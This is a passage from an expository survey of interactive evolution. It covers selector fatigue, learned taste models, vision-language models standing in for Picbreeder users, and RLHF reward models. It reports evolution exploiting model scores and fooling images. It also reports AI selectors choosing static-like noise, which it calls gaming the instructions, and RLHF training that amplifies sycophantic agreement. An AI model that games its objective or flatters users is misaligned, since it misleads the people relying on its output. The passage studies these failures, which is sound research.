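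Galactic Arms Race, a video game from Stanley's research group, evolved new weapons based on how players used the existing ones. Players did not have to stop and judge the weapons, which avoided much of the fatigue that ends ordinary interactive evolution sessions. Their choices also had consequences, since a player who picked a weapon only for its looks might lose a fight.

Players may use a weapon they don't enjoy, though, because it wins or out of habit. How the program counts use also matters. If it counts shots, a feeble weapon that takes ten shots to destroy an enemy earns ten times the credit of one that takes a single shot. If it counts victories, it will favour power over variety, and a weapon that is fun but slightly weak will disappear. Either count is a written objective applied to people's behaviour, so a weapon can score well even if players don't enjoy it.

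For some products, use may still be a better guide than opinion. Counting the hours people wear a hearing aid could expose a setting that they rated highly in a short trial but later found tiring. But a mediocre setting would also score well by this measure if its wearers did not know how to change it.

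## Laboratory studies of tired and biased selectors

Researchers in interactive evolution agree that selectors get tired, but few have measured how tiredness affects selectors' choices. A tired person might choose more carelessly, stop sooner, or favour whatever is quickest to notice. The last effect would make selectors easier to game, and it has the least evidence.

### Ten or twenty generations

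Takagi cites no experiment for his limit of 10 or 20 generations. Boschetti and Takagi, in *Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion*, apply the same range to both the number of generations and the number of candidates per generation, also without measuring it. The limit appears to be a rule of thumb from people who had built and used such systems, and it is sensible given how short most Picbreeder sessions were.

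People can continue for more generations when asked to. *System Optimization Without Numerical Target* (Takagi, 1996) describes three operators who bred filters to repair distorted speech, listening to the results one at a time. All three reached generation 40. Thirty-two other listeners then compared the distorted speech with the output of each operator's filters from generations 10, 20 and 40, and significantly preferred all nine repaired versions. The published tests compare the filtered speech only with the distorted original, so they don't show whether the last 30 generations improved the sound or whether the operators were by then too tired to make progress.

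A limit on the number of generations also doesn't account for how much work each one involves. Rating 20 sounds in each of 20 generations takes 400 judgements, while a Picbreeder user could complete 20 generations with little more than 20 selections.

### One person and sixty faces

Takagi's claim that evolutionary search tolerates fluctuating ratings has slightly more evidence behind it. In *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, which he cites, Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996) measured the fluctuation in one person's ratings. The person rated 20 cartoon faces from each of generations 1, 10 and 20, five times each in shuffled order, making 300 ratings in all. The researchers took the standard deviation of each face's five ratings as the fluctuation, then added random errors of that size to a simulated search.

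The simulation was designed to compare rating scales. Over the first 20 generations, the search progressed at about the same rate with a coarse scale as with a nearly continuous one, even with the added errors. The researchers report correlations of at least 0.99 between the progress curves, but two curves that both fall steadily correlate strongly even if one stays well above the other. The result makes it plausible that moderate carelessness does little harm in a short session, at least for a person like the one they tested.

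The person's ratings fluctuated about as much for faces from generation 20 as for faces from generation 1. This compares early and late faces, not a fresh and a tired rater, so it doesn't show that people stay consistent as they tire. Takagi and colleagues only suppose that fatigue grows over the generations and that people's criteria become vaguer. Their simulated errors were random and could not favour any kind of face, so the simulation tested the effect of carelessness but not of bias.

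Later work has mostly kept to this approach. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, still describe fatigue as the field's main problem, but recommend testing new algorithms on simulated people because real people's judgements are not repeatable. Their example simulates a person with a landscape of four bell-shaped curves, its heights rounded to a few levels to imitate a coarse rating scale. The simulation has fixed preferences and does not model fatigue. Such a test can show that an algorithm needs fewer generations, but not how real people would behave during those generations.

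### What user studies have recorded

Studies of software tools give more direct evidence because they log what people do. *Evolving machine learning workflows through interactive AutoML* (2024) describes a system that evolves the sequence of steps used to prepare data and train a model. Participants could intervene up to ten times over 35 generations. Half of them intervened seven to nine times, 65% continued through all 35 generations, and 15% stopped before the 25th. The first two interventions took the longest, and one participant spent more than 15 minutes on a single decision. The researchers concluded that fatigue was not a pressing factor.

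That seems right for a session with at most ten decisions. But the later, quicker decisions are hard to interpret, because people speed up both when they learn a task and when they get careless.

*InterEvo-TR* (2024) had 39 students, academics and professional developers score automatically written software tests for readability, from 0 to 10. Each person took part in at most ten rounds, with up to four tests in each. When a round contained at least two tests, participants gave all of them the same score 25.4% of the time, so the search got no information about which test was more readable. Some participants probably did find the tests equally readable, but two students gave high scores to most tests and finished very quickly, and the researchers suspected that they had not engaged much with the task. This suggests that people can be careless without being tired. Each participant saw different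 tests, so a change in someone's scores over the session could reflect a change in the tests instead of the person.

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024), nine people each judged nine designs, three at a time. At first they tended to point out the worst part of a design, and later the best part. The researchers thought this was because the designs had improved, but someone who saw only a log of the choices could conclude that the participants' standards had drifted. On 22% of occasions the participants expressed no preference, sometimes because they were unsure and sometimes because they wanted to see what the program would do by itself.

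All three systems avoided fatigue largely by requiring very little input from people. In the architecture study, each person made nine judgements while the program ran up to 24,000 evaluations, and a written objective counted for half the score. This is a practical way to use people's time, but we can't learn much from it about long sessions in which a person makes every choice.

Even a longer log would need careful design, because people mostly rate candidates relative to the others on the screen. The blind ratings in DarwinTunes avoided this problem, but they measured the music rather than the selector. To measure the selector, a study would have to show the same person the same candidates early and late in a session.

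### When a worse selector looks more consistent

Measuring only consistency in such a repeat test could give the wrong answer. In the earlier model of true worth (Q) and eye-catchingness (E), suppose a fresh selector scores each of fifteen candidates as Q + E plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Fatigue might double the standard deviation of the error or the weight on E.

| Selector | Correlation between repeated scores | Winner's expected Q | Winner's expected E |
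|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tired, with twice the error | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Tired, with twice the weight on E | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.42 |

Both kinds of fatigue reduce the winner's worth by the same amount. The careless selector becomes much less consistent, but the selector who relies on eye-catching features becomes more consistent and would probably also be faster. Researchers who tracked only consistency and time would conclude that this selector was improving. To detect the shift, they would need to measure worth and eye-catchingness separately, perhaps using rested judges with unlimited time to study each candidate.

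Nobody seems to have published such a test for interactive evolution, so the evidence that fatigue pushes people towards quickly noticed features is weak. Draves's complaint about flashy sheep is suggestive, but his voters were casual viewers, not tired ones. The idea is plausible because a bright colour takes less effort to judge than a good composition, but nobody knows how large the effect is or how soon it begins.

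Some remedies for fatigue could produce the same shift even in people who aren't tired. *Interactive genetic algorithms with individual fitness not assigned by human* proposes calculating a candidate's score from the time a person takes to pick it out as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, so that people don't have to enter numbers. But if a quick choice earns a candidate a higher score, the program will favour whatever makes an immediate impression.

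### Faces bred to order

Another way to look for bias is to examine what people breed. In 1993, the psychologists Victor Johnston and Melissa Franklin had people evolve a beautiful woman's face on a computer. The resulting faces tended to have fuller lips and a shorter lower jaw than an average woman's face. Women's faces already differ from men's in these ways, so the participants had exaggerated natural differences.

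This experiment shows that selection by eye can push a feature beyond its ordinary range. It is not an example of gaming, because the participants wanted a face they found beautiful and got one. It would be gaming if the face stood in for something else, such as a witness's memory of a suspect. A witness who kept choosing the more striking of two similar faces might end up with a caricature. The experiment also provides no evidence about fatigue, since a rested person may prefer the same exaggeration.

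People do not all push faces in the same direction, either. Ibáñez-Berganza, Amico and Loreto (2019), in *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness*, had people "sculpt" their favourite version of a reference face instead of rating photographs. Different people's favourites fell in distinguishable regions of the space of possible faces. Pairs of facial distances were also strongly correlated, so people who preferred a certain measurement for one feature tended to prefer particular measurements for others. Averaging many people's favourites could therefore hide most of what each person liked and produce a face that is nobody's favourite.

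Johnston and Franklin's result suggests that people's tastes are partly shared, and the later study suggests that they are also substantially personal. Neither study distinguishes lasting taste from a momentary response to whatever stands out.

### Choosing by looking

If clicking and rating tire people out, a program could simply watch where they look. Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, proposed scoring each candidate by

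f = αd + βt + γp

where d is how long the person looks at it, t is how many times their gaze moves to it, and p is the average size of their pupils while they do so. The weights α, β and γ have to come from experiment. The method assumes that people look more at what they like.

An eye-tracker was still very expensive, so the researchers imitated one by asking users to move a mouse to wherever they were looking. Users tried to breed the lightest colour from screens of eight. The researchers show colours becoming lighter over nine generations, but users could also click on a favourite, which changed its score, so gaze was not the only guide. The researchers predicted that eye-tracking would at least double the number of generations a person could manage, but acknowledged that they could not yet give meaningful quantitative results.

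They then tried a real eye-tracker. Pallez, Brisson and Baccino (2008), in *Towards a human eye behavior model by applying Data Mining Techniques*, had 81 people look for the lightest of eight coloured squares on a total of 7,350 screens. The colours were random and nothing evolved. They divided the squares into five equally common classes, from darkest to lightest, and trained a program to predict each square's class from people's gaze. Its best version was right 28.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

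When the program put a square in the lightest class, it was right 41% of the time, and 68% of such squares belonged to one of the two lightest classes. But it also put 39% of the lightest squares in the darkest class. So a look was a fair sign that a square was light, but squares that people ignored were not reliably dark. Some squares received no recorded look, and the researchers suggest that people judged these with their peripheral vision. Pupil size was also unreliable, because it rose when the experiment moved to another office.

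This test favoured gaze because a light square is both the right answer and likely to catch the eye. In most tasks, the most eye-catching picture can differ from the best one. People may stare at a picture because it is ugly, puzzling or full of detail, and they may recognise an old favourite at a glance. In terms of the model, gaze measures eye-catchingness directly and worth only indirectly, so using it to spare people the effort of rating could put more weight on E from the first generation.

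Gaze is a more reasonable substitute for deliberate choice when the person is looking for one well-defined quality, the candidates are about equally complicated, and nothing else on the screen distracts them. Even then, it would be sensible to ask the person for an occasional deliberate choice as a check.

Pallez and colleagues also hoped to detect tiredness from eyelid closure. In an earlier paper, they had suggested watching for shorter looks, but conceded that these might mean the user was bored or that the search was nearing a good result. The 81 participants stopped whenever they felt tired, after about 91 screens on average. Comparing their first and last screens might show whether tired people miss the lightest square more often, but the published results give only each person's averages.

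### Making each choice easier

Most remedies keep the person in charge and try to make choosing easier. The rating-scale study by Takagi and colleagues also had 18 people breed cartoon faces, rating them on either a slider with 196 positions or a five-point scale. When faces appeared one at a time, people found the five-point scale significantly easier. In a second test, ten people preferred to give rough scores first, then adjust them with the slider once the program had sorted the faces.

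Takagi's survey describes the first result as a significant reduction in fatigue. But the participants used each method for only three generations and then judged how easy it was to enter scores. An easier method may well be less tiring, but that would have to be tested over a longer session.

According to Takagi, two other remedies did well in simulation but did not significantly reduce fatigue in tests with people. One was a display that sorted candidates by their predicted ratings, and the other sped up the search by fitting a smooth curve to earlier ratings. It worked better to let people lock a feature, such as the eyes, once it looked right. Each step took 30% longer, but people finished sooner and produced a face significantly closer to the target. This is unusually good evidence because it rests on a comparison with an external target instead of on how people said they felt.

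Paired comparison simplifies the task further, because the selector only has to decide which of two candidates is better. This particularly helps with sounds, because the listener has to remember only one while hearing the other. A knockout tournament finds the best of n candidates in n − 1 comparisons, or 15 for 16 candidates, but it ranks the others badly. Even if every judgement is correct, there is a 7 in 15 chance that the second-best candidate is in the same half of the draw as the best and goes out before the final.

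*Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) avoids this problem by giving each candidate its own challenger. Differential evolution usually makes a challenger by taking three other members of the population, a, b and c, and calculating

v = a + F(b − c)

where F sets the size of the step. It then mixes v with the current candidate. The person compares the two and the winner keeps the place, so no overall ranking is necessary. In a talk abstract from 2009, Takagi, in *New Frameworks of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, said that this method caused less fatigue and converged faster, and called it the best framework available at the time. The abstract gives no figures. Comparing pairs also prevents a person's rating scale from drifting, but it does not prevent bias, since the flashier of two candidates can win for the same reason as the flashiest of fifteen.

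Smaller screens similarly reduce the selector's work. A selector with perfect judgement who picks the best of fifteen candidates gains an average of 1.74 standard deviations over the mean, and one who picks the best of four gains 1.03. The smaller screen thus gives 59% of the gain with 27% as many candidates to look at. However, it requires more generations, and each generation offers fewer chances to see a rare mutation. Small screens are therefore better suited to refining an existing design than to searching for a new one.

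### Adding novelty search

A program can also search for worthwhile alternatives between rounds of human selection. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley tested this on the robot mazes that Lehman and Stanley had used for novelty search. The user saw twelve robots' paths through the maze, selected the promising ones, and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred ordinary offspring. "Novelty" ran novelty search in the background, starting from the selected robots, until it had found enough new behaviours to fill the screen. "Optimize" bred robots that ended closer to the exit.

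Six people who already knew evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times, and Woolley and Stanley compared these 60 runs with fully automatic searches. One automatic search rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route, to address the possible objection that users had an advantage because they could see the way out.

| Method | Mean robots tested, medium maze | Mean robots tested, hard maze |
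|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Waypoints along the route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Distance to the exit | 55,066 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

The runs with a person also took less time, averaging 294 seconds on the medium maze and 402 on the hard one. Novelty search alone took 2.8 and 3.5 times as long. The waypoint results suggest the users contributed more than knowledge of the route. Woolley and Stanley think people also noticed signs of trouble that would be awkward to put into a formula, such as a robot making unnecessary loops.

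Users made about 30 choices per maze on average, more than Takagi's 10 to 20 generations, and pressed "Novelty" for about half of them. The number of choices varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40.5 on the medium maze. Over all ten runs, each person made roughly 310 choices. The results are averages, so they don't show whether people chose worse or gave up more easily by the tenth run. "Optimize" also relied on a written objective and accounted for 22% of the choices on the medium maze and 12% on the hard one.

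These savings are relative to programs that ran without a person. Woolley and Stanley did not test ordinary interactive evolution, so their experiment cannot show how many choices novelty search saved the users. They could have measured that directly by having the same people solve the mazes with only the "Step" button.

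## Experiments that replaced the human selector with a model

The usual way to reduce selector fatigue is to ask people for fewer choices and predict the rest. A program records what someone picks, trains a model to predict further picks, and uses those predictions to select in the person's place. Some programs return to the person every few rounds to correct the model, while others stop asking. Takagi doubted that anyone could build a perfect model of one person's taste, but a rough one can still save effort if the person keeps correcting it. The reward models in RLHF are also trained to predict human preferences.

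A taste model is a formula that scores candidates, even though nobody wrote it by hand. So evolution can exploit its mistakes, just as it exploits those in a written objective.

### Learning from a few choices

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried to automate the breeding of pictures like those of Sims. They tested five neural network designs, hoping to learn a user's preferences and then evolve similar pictures without the user. According to Norton, Heath and Ventura, in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, Baluja's team labelled the user's selections as good examples and fed the network every pixel. The team had little success, because each picture contained many pixels and the user had made few choices.

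In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* (Machado, Romero and Manaris, 2008), the best network had an error of 0.20 on images it had not been trained on. Random scores with the same overall distribution as the training scores had an error of 0.24, so the network had learned very little that applied to new images.

The labels may have been part of the problem. People select an image because it is better than the others on the screen, so a fairly dull picture can be selected if the others are duller. Training the network to treat every selected picture as good discards that comparison. Machado and colleagues add that even a perfect copy of the user's taste would probably lead evolution back to pictures like those the user had already bred, since the training images came from the same system.

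Later projects gave their models less to learn. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* describes a program that helped people design a vibrating part for a micromachine. Four simple rules predicted the user's score 77% of the time on average, which cut human effort by 51%. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation tests but worse on data from the study's users, who scored designs in very different ways, so a model trained on some people may not suit others.

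### Synthetic fitness

*Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (Llorà, Sastry and colleagues, 2005) describes a model based on a person's comparisons of candidates in an interactive genetic algorithm (iGA). The University of Illinois patent *Methods and systems for interactive computing* describes the method in detail. The person sees two candidates and picks the better one or calls it a draw. The program then counts how many other candidates each one beats, directly or through a chain of comparisons, and how many beat it.

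Suppose someone prefers A to B, C to D, and then A to C, which implies that A also beats D. If each candidate's score is its wins minus its losses, counting that implied result, A gets 3, C gets 0, B gets −1 and D gets −2. These three choices rank all four candidates, but B's place is a guess because the person never compared B with C or D. B lost only to the overall winner and may well be the second best.

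The program then fits a formula, called the synthetic fitness, to the ranking so that it can score candidates nobody has judged. A second search evolves candidates that score well on this formula. The person compares some of them with earlier candidates, and the program fits the formula again.

The patent requires the formula to keep the judged candidates in the right order and to extrapolate to candidates beyond them. Some earlier systems gave each new candidate the average score of the most similar ones that the person had judged. Such an average can never exceed the highest score so far, so it does not steer the search beyond the judged candidates.

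The inventors tested the method on OneMax, a standard exercise in which the best string of zeros and ones is the one with the most ones. One user, who had no experience with such programs and did not know what the problem was, completed ten runs at each of eight string lengths from 4 to 32. The method needed three to seven times fewer evaluations than theory predicts for an ordinary interactive algorithm, which the user did not try.

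OneMax suits the method unusually well because every digit counts equally and independently, which means a linear formula can describe the goal exactly. According to the patent, a more complicated formula may be needed when features interact, as they do in pictures, where a colour that improves one shape may spoil another.

The same comparisons can reveal contradictions, such as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The program finds the loop and deletes the oldest of these choices. The inventors also used the method to tune a speech synthesiser, and only two of 15 experiments ended with a contradiction. This is encouraging, but people who make fewer comparisons have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Deleting the oldest choice makes sense if people are learning what they want, but if they are getting tired, it deletes their most reliable choice.

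Hornby and Bongard (2012), in *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, used the model of the user's taste much more heavily between choices. Their program showed 15 designs at a time but kept a population of 75, which it evolved for 25 generations against the model before showing the next screen. One version of the model predicted which of two designs the user would prefer, and the other gave each design a score. Both versions beat ordinary interactive evolution, and predicting comparisons worked better than predicting scores. The best results came up to 2.7 times faster and were 15 times more reliable.

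In this test, a program replaced the human user and scored each drawing on how well it formed a square, based on whether its four lines met, had equal lengths and formed right angles. The taste model had no access to these measurements and had to use other features of the drawings, which made the test harder. Still, the model was learning a fixed formula, so the test did not cover users who get tired or lose interest in squares.

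### High scores for the wrong pictures

A taste model is useful because it can extrapolate, but this also makes it easy to exploit. Suppose someone likes brighter pictures up to a point, and the true appeal of a picture with brightness b is b(1.3 − b). The person judges three pictures with brightnesses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, whose true appeals are 0.22, 0.36 and 0.42. A straight line fitted to these points ranks all three correctly and predicts an appeal of 0.63 for a completely white picture (b = 1). The search therefore moves toward white, although its true appeal is only 0.30. Lehman and colleagues compare such results to stories in which a genie grants a wish too literally.

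If the program shows the white picture to the person, the person rejects it in the next comparison and the model improves. The methods of Llorà and of Hornby and Bongard both include this correction. Baluja and colleagues intended their system to stop asking the person, which would remove the correction.

Machado and colleagues found that an accurate model can fail in much the same way. They trained a network to distinguish 3,322 paintings by 14 famous artists from 3,500 pictures that their evolutionary program had generated at random. It misclassified fewer than 1% of the test images. They then used the program to evolve a population of 50 pictures, selecting for those the network would classify as paintings. The network classified the best picture as a painting from the fourth generation, and with near certainty by the tenth.

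Part of the reason was that the random pictures were mostly either very simple or full of noise, while paintings tend to be in between, so a picture of medium complexity was more like a painting than like the random pictures. The accuracy figure was correct for the kinds of picture in the two collections, but evolution soon produced pictures unlike those in either.

Machado and colleagues wanted their program to change its style, so they added all the evolved pictures to the "not a painting" collection, retrained the network and started again. Norton and colleagues write that Machado's group repeated the process twelve times and that the program's style changed dramatically. Each retraining closed off the latest shortcut, but no person was judging the pictures, so nothing ensured that the next style would be better.

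In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved images and scored them by how confidently a neural network assigned them a label. The networks had been trained to recognise photographs or handwritten digits. Some of the images came from CPPNs, the kind of network that draws Picbreeder's pictures. The classifiers gave labels with more than 99% confidence to patterns in which people could see no object. Some patterns contained a fragment of the labelled object, such as stripes in the colours of a school bus, while others looked like television static.

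The three researchers also retrained the classifiers with these fooling images as an extra category. This made the photograph classifier much harder to fool, but evolution kept finding new images that fooled the digit classifier. They later used a classifier more constructively in a system called the Innovation Engine. Earle and colleagues describe the system as novelty search that uses the classifier's internal representation to measure how different two images are.

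### Picbreeder without people

Vision-language models can both label and discuss a picture, which makes them more plausible substitutes for a human selector. Several recent systems use these models, or text-only language models, to judge what is interesting. In OMNI, by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, a language model judges which tasks are worth learning next.

Earle and colleagues had vision-language models do everything Picbreeder's users did. At the start of each session, the model saw 100 published images, drawn from much the same groups as those on the site's front page, and either branched from one of them or started from scratch. It then bred images for 20 generations, using the same screen size as the site's users and similar controls, and published one image with a title. Once the archive held 100 images, a fresh copy of the model rated some of the archived images from 1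 to 5 after every five publications.

Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, with ten agents working in parallel, and the researchers repeated each condition with six random seeds. The default model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see the current step and the one before it. The researchers fixed the session length because the models otherwise published in quick succession, often sharing every small variation of an image, even when warned against it.

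Using models avoids human fatigue but is not especially cheap. A run of about 10,000 images, in which each model has access to its whole session, costs around $10,000, or about $1 per image. This works out to five cents per generation, the same amount Lehman and Miikkulainen paid a person to rate nine images.

No formula scored the images during evolution, but the model's instructions included a broad goal: "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." The model was free to choose which object to pursue. The paper nevertheless describes the agents as having no explicit objective.

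### Measuring the archives

The researchers compared the archives on four measures.

- *Semantic recall* shows how closely an archive's best images match 1,824 names of everyday things. The paper's definition describes a distance, which would make lower scores better, but its results and captions treat higher scores as better. The human archive also scores higher than random choice, so the published figures presumably measure similarity.
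- *Visual coverage* shows how widely the images vary in appearance. The program starts with one image and repeatedly adds the image farthest from those it already has, until it has 100. The score is the distance from this set to the image that it covers worst, so higher means more varied.
- *Semantic coverage* applies the same calculation to one-sentence captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- *Tree balance* shows how evenly the branches of the family tree divide the descendants. It is low when most images descend from a few favourites. A high score is not necessarily good, because choosing at random produces a very balanced tree.

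| | Human archive | Random choice | Default model | 1,000 personalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic recall | 0.089 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| Visual coverage | 0.681 | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.665 |
| Semantic coverage | 0.730 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.734 |
| Tree balance | 0.363 | 0.540 | 0.235 | 0.476 |

The default model closed roughly three quarters of the gap between random choice and people in semantic recall, but almost none of the gap in visual coverage. It could breed recognisable images, but its archives contained dozens that were nearly identical, especially of shapes like foxes and fishbones. The low tree balance fits this, since the model kept branching from the same few images.

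The coverage scores understate this repetition. An archive that scores 0.614 must contain at least 101 images that are all at least 0.614 apart, but the other 1,900 or so could be copies of one another without lowering the score.

Earle and colleagues also compare the car that people bred with one of the model's cars. People reached theirs by way of a face, an eye and a frog. The model's came from an abstract bird by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. They think people take larger steps between publications than the model does. One pair of cars is little evidence for that, but the idea fits the difference in variety.

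### Random choices, memory and personalities

Since people sometimes choose on a whim, the researchers replaced some of the model's selections with random ones. When a quarter of them were random, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717, with no measurable loss of recall. When three quarters were random, recall fell to 0.084 and the images were less sharp. When all selections within each session were random, the model still chose which published images to branch from. The resulting archives contained a few recognisable forms, but their recall of 0.082 was barely above that of fully random choice.

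Random selection had little effect on the model's tendency to favour a few lineages. When a quarter of selections were random, tree balance rose only from 0.235 to 0.249, within the margin of error. The images looked more varied, but most still descended from the same few ancestors.

Memory had a less predictable effect.

| Earlier steps the model could see | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
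|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| 1 (default) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| The whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |

Without memory, the model often published duplicates, and its archives were visually much less varied than random ones. Showing it one earlier step helped a lot, perhaps because it could then detect that it was repeating itself, but showing it ten made the results worse. Several of the ten-step runs filled up with almost photographic views of soda cans from above, which rarely appeared at other memory lengths. The researchers suggest that a model with a longer record of its own choices may keep reinforcing a goal it has already settled on.

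Variety recovered when the model could see the whole session, but memory may not have been the cause. In this condition only, the model also had instructions to explain how its image differed from those in the archive and to avoid publishing anything redundant or boring.

The third change was to give the model different personalities. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote 1,000 short descriptions, such as "You act like a plumber searching for leaks in the visual pipes." Each session used one at random. With a pool of ten, visual coverage did not improve. Under one personality, the model looked for the red of terracotta clay and published many almost identical red squares. Visual coverage rose to 0.659 with 100 personalities and to 0.665 with 1,000, close to the human archive's coverage.

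Earle and colleagues attribute the difference to what each personality could find among the 100 images it was offered. A personality in a pool of ten would usually see some of its own earlier work and continue from it, whereas one in a pool of 1,000 would usually have to start from an image that suited another personality, as Stanley did when he branched from someone else's alien face. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that the 1,000 personalities might also have divided the archive into many small territories.

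### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Between 10% and 20% of the images in the archives with many personalities were dense, mostly grey patterns in which the researchers could not recognise anything. These patterns were virtually absent from the other conditions with the same model, and they did not look like the noise that random selection produced.

The researchers compare these images to adversarial attacks, which are inputs built to make a model respond wrongly, and cite the fooling images of 2015. They suspect that each pattern passed through the sessions of many personalities and came to satisfy several of them at once. Asking a model to caption the same pattern repeatedly would help test this, because a pattern that suits many preferences should receive many different descriptions.

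The patterns also distort the comparison with people. They had by far the highest semantic coverage of any images because Gemini wrote such varied captions for them. The 1,000 personalities scored 0.734 and the human archive 0.730, a difference well within the margin of error, and part of the personalities' score seems to come from captions describing things that were not in the images.

The personalities given to the model may explain some of the noise. The paper prints a sample of 40, and three of them like images that resemble bad television reception, video feedback or faulty videotape. A model that followed those descriptions would be right to choose something like static. But this cannot explain why other models drifted towards noise in shorter runs without such personalities. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite filled its archives with similar patterns, and two smaller Qwen models produced little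 else.

Choosing noise is a fairly clear case of gaming, because the instructions called for familiar objects and the patterns do not resemble any. Each soda can, by contrast, is a good answer to the instructions, but the selector published too many of them. The terracotta squares likewise fit one personality's criteria exactly. In these cases, the selector's choices met its criteria, but the criteria were too narrow to produce a varied archive.

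Evolution reached soda cans and static because the models kept choosing them, even though no formula rewarded either. Removing the written objective therefore does not remove preferences that evolution can exploit. It may make them harder to notice, because there is no formula to inspect and the preference appears only after hundreds of sessions.

Using one model for every session makes this worse. When BurnedDirt kept breeding straight lines on Picbreeder, other users could ignore them and breed insects. But a quirk in Gemini affects every session in a run, and Gemini also rates the images that later sessions will see. Personalities change the instructions but not the model or any weaknesses it has.

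### How far the comparison goes

The main results come from a single model, and others behaved differently. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept choosing mushroom shapes. A more capable model is therefore not always a better selector, and these results may not hold for later models. The researchers also changed one thing at a time, so the effect of combining many personalities with occasional random choices is unknown.

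No people judged the archives. The researchers found the human images more evocative and varied, but they knew which were which, and all their measures except tree balance depend on models. They recommend studies with human judges. Having people label the images without seeing the titles would be especially useful, because it would show how many of the model's recognisable objects are recognisable only to models.

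There is also only one human archive to compare with, Picbreeder's. The six runs in each condition show how much the models' results vary by chance, but nobody can rerun Picbreeder's history to see how much people's results would vary. Unlike the models, Picbreeder's users could browse the site freely and see tags and titles.

In an appendix, Earle and colleagues examined one network, which drew a skull that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had bred. They changed its connection weights one at a time, as Kumar and colleagues had done with the human-bred Skull. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, whereas the same kind of change had often ruined the picture in the copy of Skull trained by gradient descent. However, they found no connection that neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The smooth changes suggest that a network can be fairly orderly without a human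 selector, but this skull was cruder than the human-bred one, and one example cannot separate the effect of the model's choices from that of NEAT's gradual growth.

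## Experiments on training AI from human feedback

Developers of AI systems, like designers of interactive evolution, needed more judgments than people had time to give. They also trained a model to predict human preferences, which in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is called the reward model. It can score far more outputs during training than people could.

### From comparisons to a trained system

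Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called it a tie or declined to compare them. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The paper cites an earlier one on Picbreeder as related work.

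The reward model gives each output a score, r, and predicts the person's choice from the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities best fit the recorded choices. For example, if three people in four prefer a to b, the best-fitting lead is ln 3, or about 1.10. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

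The program then trains the system to produce outputs with high scores. For language models, it usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

maximise (average r) − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β reduces the penalty for this movement. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

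Suppose the starting model corrects a user's mistake 90% of the time and agrees with it 10% of the time, and three in four raters prefer agreement. The reward gap is then ln 3, so each unit of β triples the odds that the model agrees. It agrees 25% of the time when β is 1, 50% when β is 2, and 90% when β is 4. Strong training can therefore make the model nearly always give a reply that only a moderate majority prefers. The penalty limits how far the model moves but not the direction. A reply that the starting model never gives will still have zero probability after training, just as a breeder cannot select a shape that mutation never produces.

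Shapira and colleagues prove that, in this ideal case, the change in how often a behaviour occurs equals its covariance with e^(βr), divided by the average of e^(βr). This is the selection term of the Price equation, with e^(βr) in place of the number of offspring. Any trait that tends to accompany high scores will spread, whether or not the raters cared about it. The DarwinTunes researchers applied the Price equation to music.

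With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a reward function the researchers spent two hours writing produced a much less elegant flip. This result modestly favors human choice over a written objective, though the same researchers supplied the comparisons and judged the elegance.

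However, the person has to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons for the game Pong at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only from early play, so it gave poor guidance once the play changed.

### Four differences from Picbreeder

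| | Picbreeder | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the selected candidates | The user sees every image before making it a parent | People see a sample, and the reward model scores the rest |
| Number of selections | About 20 by a person for each published image | Hundreds or thousands by people, then far more by the reward model |
| Result | A growing archive of images | One trained system |
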